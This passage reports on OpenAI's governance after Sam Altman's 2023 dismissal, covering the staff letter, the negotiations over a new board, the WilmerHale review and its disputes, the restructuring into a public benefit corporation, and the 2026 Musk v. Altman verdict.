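Murati defended her actions in an interview at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she said that she had felt clear about each decision and had acted to protect the mission and the team, but that she would now push harder for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency. The Next Web reports her as saying that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, whereas Shopifreaks reports that it would have done so without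 Altman's return. Only the second version implies that the dismissal could not have worked.

### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary. Around 500 had signed when it became public that morning. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 signatures by the afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Other counts give 745.

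The signatories wanted every current director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported that they also asked for two new lead independent directors, Taylor and the former director Will Hurd. They said they would leave "imminently" if the directors stayed, and wrote that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees." Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text of their letter.

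Altman was involved in the timing of the letter. He texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". She was still the first to sign. The exchange does not show that Altman organised the letter, and it would be difficult to manufacture the agreement of 97% of a company in a day.

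Money gave employees one strong reason to sign. Before the dismissal, Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees could sell shares to outside investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so employees had few other chances to turn their equity into cash. Press reports said the dismissal had put the sale at risk. If employees believed that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, they could expect to lose a great deal of money unless he came back. (The sale did go ahead after his return.)

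But money cannot fully explain the employees' actions. Brockman, Pachocki and the other early leavers resigned before Microsoft had offered them anything, and many employees admired Altman or simply wanted the company to survive. Some may have signed out of fear. Toner alleged in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Not signing would also have become more conspicuous as the list grew, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought than the first few hundred.

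The directors made all of this worse for themselves by not explaining the firing to employees, who were being asked to risk their jobs and equity. The letter accused them of failing to provide evidence for their allegations against Altman, and SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, complained that they had not explained themselves even inside the company. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the phrase in the public announcement, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to GeekWire.

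The directors had explained their reasons to Murati on Sunday, but not to most of the other signatories. The directors could hardly have published their best evidence without exposing her as its source, which may be part of why they said so little.

### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever signed the letter too, although it demanded his resignation. PYMNTS quotes the message he posted that Monday: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could "to reunite the company".

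His testimony makes the likely reason fairly clear. He still thought the complaints against Altman were true, but he did not accept that the mission could justify destroying OpenAI, and by Monday its destruction looked quite possible. He also denied that he had worried about his equity on the Saturday after the dismissal.

Murati saw Sutskever's signature as a breakthrough. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and when he asked whether it was for real this time, she wrote that Sutskever had signed. But four people remained on the board after Friday, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still outnumbered Sutskever three to one. Under the 2016 bylaws, the three could have removed him as a director. They had the power to refuse Altman's return throughout, and were still refusing on Monday night.

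The other directors had lost the support of Ilya Sutskever, the only remaining board member who worked at OpenAI and the one who had brought them the case against Altman. Nearly all the staff were also threatening to leave, and the directors risked losing most of them if they kept control of the company.

Nadella kept up the pressure in public. On Monday he said that OpenAI's governance had to change, but left open whether Microsoft would seek a board seat. "Surprises are bad," he said (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*). Murati asked Nadella to show public support for the whole team because she feared losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

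### Choosing the new board

The directors still had leverage. Under the bylaws, only existing board members could elect new ones, so neither the staff nor Microsoft could install a new board. If the directors had all resigned without choosing successors, nobody would have had clear authority to reinstate Altman. The two sides therefore had to agree on who would replace them.

On Tuesday morning Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and the plan then was for a board of five. Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept particular candidates. When GeekWire first reported on this thread, the court had blacked out most of the names, but an unredacted version became public when Nadella testified in May 2026.

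Scott gave a "strong strong no" to one candidate, Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested William "Bing" Gordon, a veteran games executive, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Nadella put forward Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

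Musk's lawyers argued that the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity in which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Asked why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He thought OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep it from collapsing.

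By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith objected to Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, calling him "so mercurial" and the choice "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Summers stayed on the list. The exchange suggests that Altman was consulting Microsoft about a compromise he did not much like, and that Microsoft could rule out some candidates but could not pick the board.

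Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as CEO (404 Media, *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). The new board was the one Altman had proposed, with Taylor as its chair. However, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). Toner and McCauley, members of the old board, left.

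These terms gave the four directors more than the staff letter had offered. The letter had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and an inquiry would examine the complaints they had failed to explain in public. In return, they gave up their decision to fire Altman. In a message to the company, Altman thanked the three independent directors and said he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, who also lost his board seat. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Shear's time as interim chief executive ended after about two days.

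## The WilmerHale review, the new board and the disputes that followed

The inquiry into the dismissal, which Altman had accepted as part of the deal for his return, began on 8 December 2023. OpenAI announced that day that a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo, the only other director, had voted to dismiss Altman and did not sit on the committee.

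Taylor and Summers had played no part in the dismissal, but they had a stake in Altman's reinstatement. They had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back. If the review had found that he had to be removed, they would have faced the staff who had threatened to resign in November.

### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI published the results of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. The firm's lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens" of interviews with members of the old board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They looked at the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and at further problems they found themselves. Only the committee's summary of their findings, a few paragraphs long, is public.

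According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. Taylor told reporters that the breakdown also involved Brockman (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, which called Altman "not consistently candid", had accurately recounted its decision and reasons. WilmerHale therefore confirmed that candour was the directors' real reason, but did not say whether they were right about him.

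WilmerHale ruled out several other causes: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list does not include Altman's statements to the directors. Some of the directors' complaints were about safety reviews, which is consistent with ruling out product safety if they objected to being misinformed about OpenAI's safety procedures and did not think any particular product was dangerous.

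The review criticised how the directors had removed Altman. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever's later testimony supports most of these findings.

The review's most quoted finding is that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second part is much weaker support for Altman than it sounds, because very little short of serious crime or fraud would oblige a board to fire a chief executive. Much less serious conduct can still be a good reason for dismissal. The finding is therefore compatible with the directors having made either a sound decision or a foolish one that was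 within their authority.

The summary also leaves out every individual allegation. It does not address whether Altman should have told the board about the startup fund, whether he gave Murati a false account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, or whether he misreported what McCauley thought of Toner.

After hearing the findings, Taylor and Summers recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". If "we" meant the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman sixteen weeks earlier.

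### The missing report

WilmerHale produced no written report for OpenAI, although its investigations of the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest American accounting scandals, had led to published reports hundreds of pages long. Farrow, the New Yorker reporter, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that he and Marantz had confirmed that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings. He said many legal experts found this extraordinary and many people at OpenAI found it shocking. Six insiders told the New Yorker that the purpose was to limit transparency.

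A more ordinary explanation is that lawyers sometimes give sensitive findings orally because opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain a written report. OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits, since Musk had filed his first one a week before the announcement. Whatever the reason, people outside the committee have no written report they can use to check the conclusion. Farrow also pointed out that the lack of a document could matter if OpenAI sold shares to the public, since Delaware law lets shareholders demand certain corporate records.

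Some observers doubted the review before OpenAI announced its result. A commenter on *An OA update*, a forum discussion from March 2024, predicted that it would exonerate Altman and thought its scope had probably been too narrow from the start. This was speculation, and OpenAI described a broader review, in which WilmerHale was free to pursue issues that the old board had never heard about. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell how far the lawyers used that freedom.

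A second dispute concerns who received the briefings. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned several briefings to the committee but none to the full board. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received one, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was "simply a lie". Farrow wrote that Altman's statement appeared to be untrue, but that Altman might have been misinformed. He also reported that some directors thought the briefing should have taken place.

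The evidence on whether WilmerHale briefed the directors who joined after its review consists of one anonymous source's claim and Altman's stated belief to the contrary. Those directors could easily settle the question, since each knows whether they were briefed. The answer has some practical importance because they are supposed to supervise Altman, and the review is the only formal inquiry into whether he misled their predecessors.

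### The exchange in The Economist

In an article for The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them, Business Insider reported. Their experience on OpenAI's nonprofit board gave them some authority on the question. The board was an unusually ambitious attempt at self-government, with full legal power over the business, but it had failed to uphold its most important decision, the firing of Altman.

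Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reports that the former members stood by Altman's dismissal because they believed the board's job was to supervise OpenAI independently and hold it to its public purpose. They thought that later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, boded ill for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led safety research together, had both left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

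Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They rejected the claim that worries about AI safety had required Altman's dismissal, citing WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about the pace of development. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI had been discussing it with governments. That same week, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee led by directors.

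The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus sharply criticised the reply in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that Taylor and Summers had answered a charge the old board never made. The old board had complained about candour, and the review had found a breakdown in trust, which their article did not mention. Marcus also thought it safe to conclude from the review that Altman's actions had contributed to the breakdown, because if the directors had imagined the problem, OpenAI would have said so.

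Marcus is right that the safety finding does not answer the complaint about candour. His further inference is reasonable, but WilmerHale did not publish any such conclusion. The description of Altman as "highly forthcoming" at least partly answers the complaint, but it concerns his behaviour towards different directors in a later period, for much of which he knew that lawyers were examining his honesty. It is decent evidence that the new board could work with him, but little evidence of how he had treated the old one.

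Neither pair of directors disputed the argument for regulation, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI's board could be relied on until regulation was in place, which depended on who its members were.

### Who controls OpenAI now

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the review's findings. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested during the November talks; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Brockman stayed on as an executive but did not get a board seat at that time.

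The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and set up a committee on the organisation's mission. Some of these changes matched the former directors' complaints, although OpenAI did not make the connection. Toner had objected that Altman did not disclose his role in the startup fund, and employees had reportedly been afraid to approach the board about him. Conflicts of interest were still an issue at the 2026 trial, where, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman had a financial stake: Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently.

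Microsoft joined the new board as a non-voting observer, which let it attend meetings but not take part in decisions. The seat would have spared it another surprise like Altman's firing. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, and Simo moved from the board into the company's management in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Summers resigned as a director in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. If Farrow's source is right about the briefings, Summers's departure left Taylor as the only director who had heard the review's findings directly from WilmerHale.

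In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the new company, and Microsoft received 27%. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states.

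Farrow described a dispute about how the board approved the conversion. A director apparently wanted to vote against it, a lawyer at the meeting warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny, and the director was recorded as abstaining. OpenAI denies this account.

Under the new structure, the board of OpenAI Group can dismiss Altman as chief executive. The foundation appoints that board and can replace its members, so it still has final authority, much as the nonprofit did in 2023. When the restructuring took effect, almost all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so in practice one small group would still decide whether to dismiss him.

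The rules for making the decision have changed more than the people who make it. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On other questions, directors must take shareholders into account. WilmerHale found that the 2023 dismissal did not arise from safety or security concerns. If a future board viewed a similar complaint about candour the same way, it would have to weigh what firing Altman would cost investors. The 2023 directors, whose primary duty was to humanity, could give that cost much less weight. This is an inference from the agreement's terms, and nobody has tested it.

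The present board may be less loyal to Altman than Tech Brew suggests. Its summary of the New Yorker's investigation describes the board as "filled with Altman's allies", but D'Angelo, who was still a director when the restructuring took effect, had voted to fire him, and Farrow said in April 2026 that Altman's trustworthiness was a subject of active concern within the board. Still, having seen what happened to their predecessors, even directors with serious doubts about Altman would want much stronger evidence, and a plan for keeping the staff, before voting as the four did in 2023.

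### The regulators' inquiries

The board's accusation that Altman had not been candid with directors suggested that he might not have been candid with investors either. According to press reports in February 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. No charges are known to have followed. About a week after those reports, WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about statements to investors. The finding favoured OpenAI, but it concerned the old directors' motives and did not settle whether investors had been misled.

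Competition authorities focused more on Microsoft's role. In December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began examining whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because it thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control. The European Commission had concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. These decisions are consistent with Microsoft's limited influence over the choice of the new board.

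### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission for profit. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed a federal one in August. None of his claims required the jury to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, but the events of November 2023 came in as evidence on other points. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, and Microsoft's texts about board candidates to criticize the company's influence over OpenAI.

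According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board, award damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars and end OpenAI's for-profit status. The first of these remedies resembled the old board's decision to fire him.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had brought two of his claims too late, so it did not decide whether they had merit. The third claim depended on one of those two and failed with it, according to Field's *Jury dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026).

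According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk occurred before 2021. Altman's dismissal came well after that, three months before Musk first sued. The jury could therefore accept OpenAI's argument without judging what Altman had told his directors in 2022 and 2023. Although witnesses had spent hours answering questions about his honesty, the verdict did not decide whether he had been honest.

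Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, was unsure whether the courts would address the underlying issues even on appeal. "It's not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them," he said in remarks reprinted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*. An appeal would be about Musk's claims, and the former directors have brought none.
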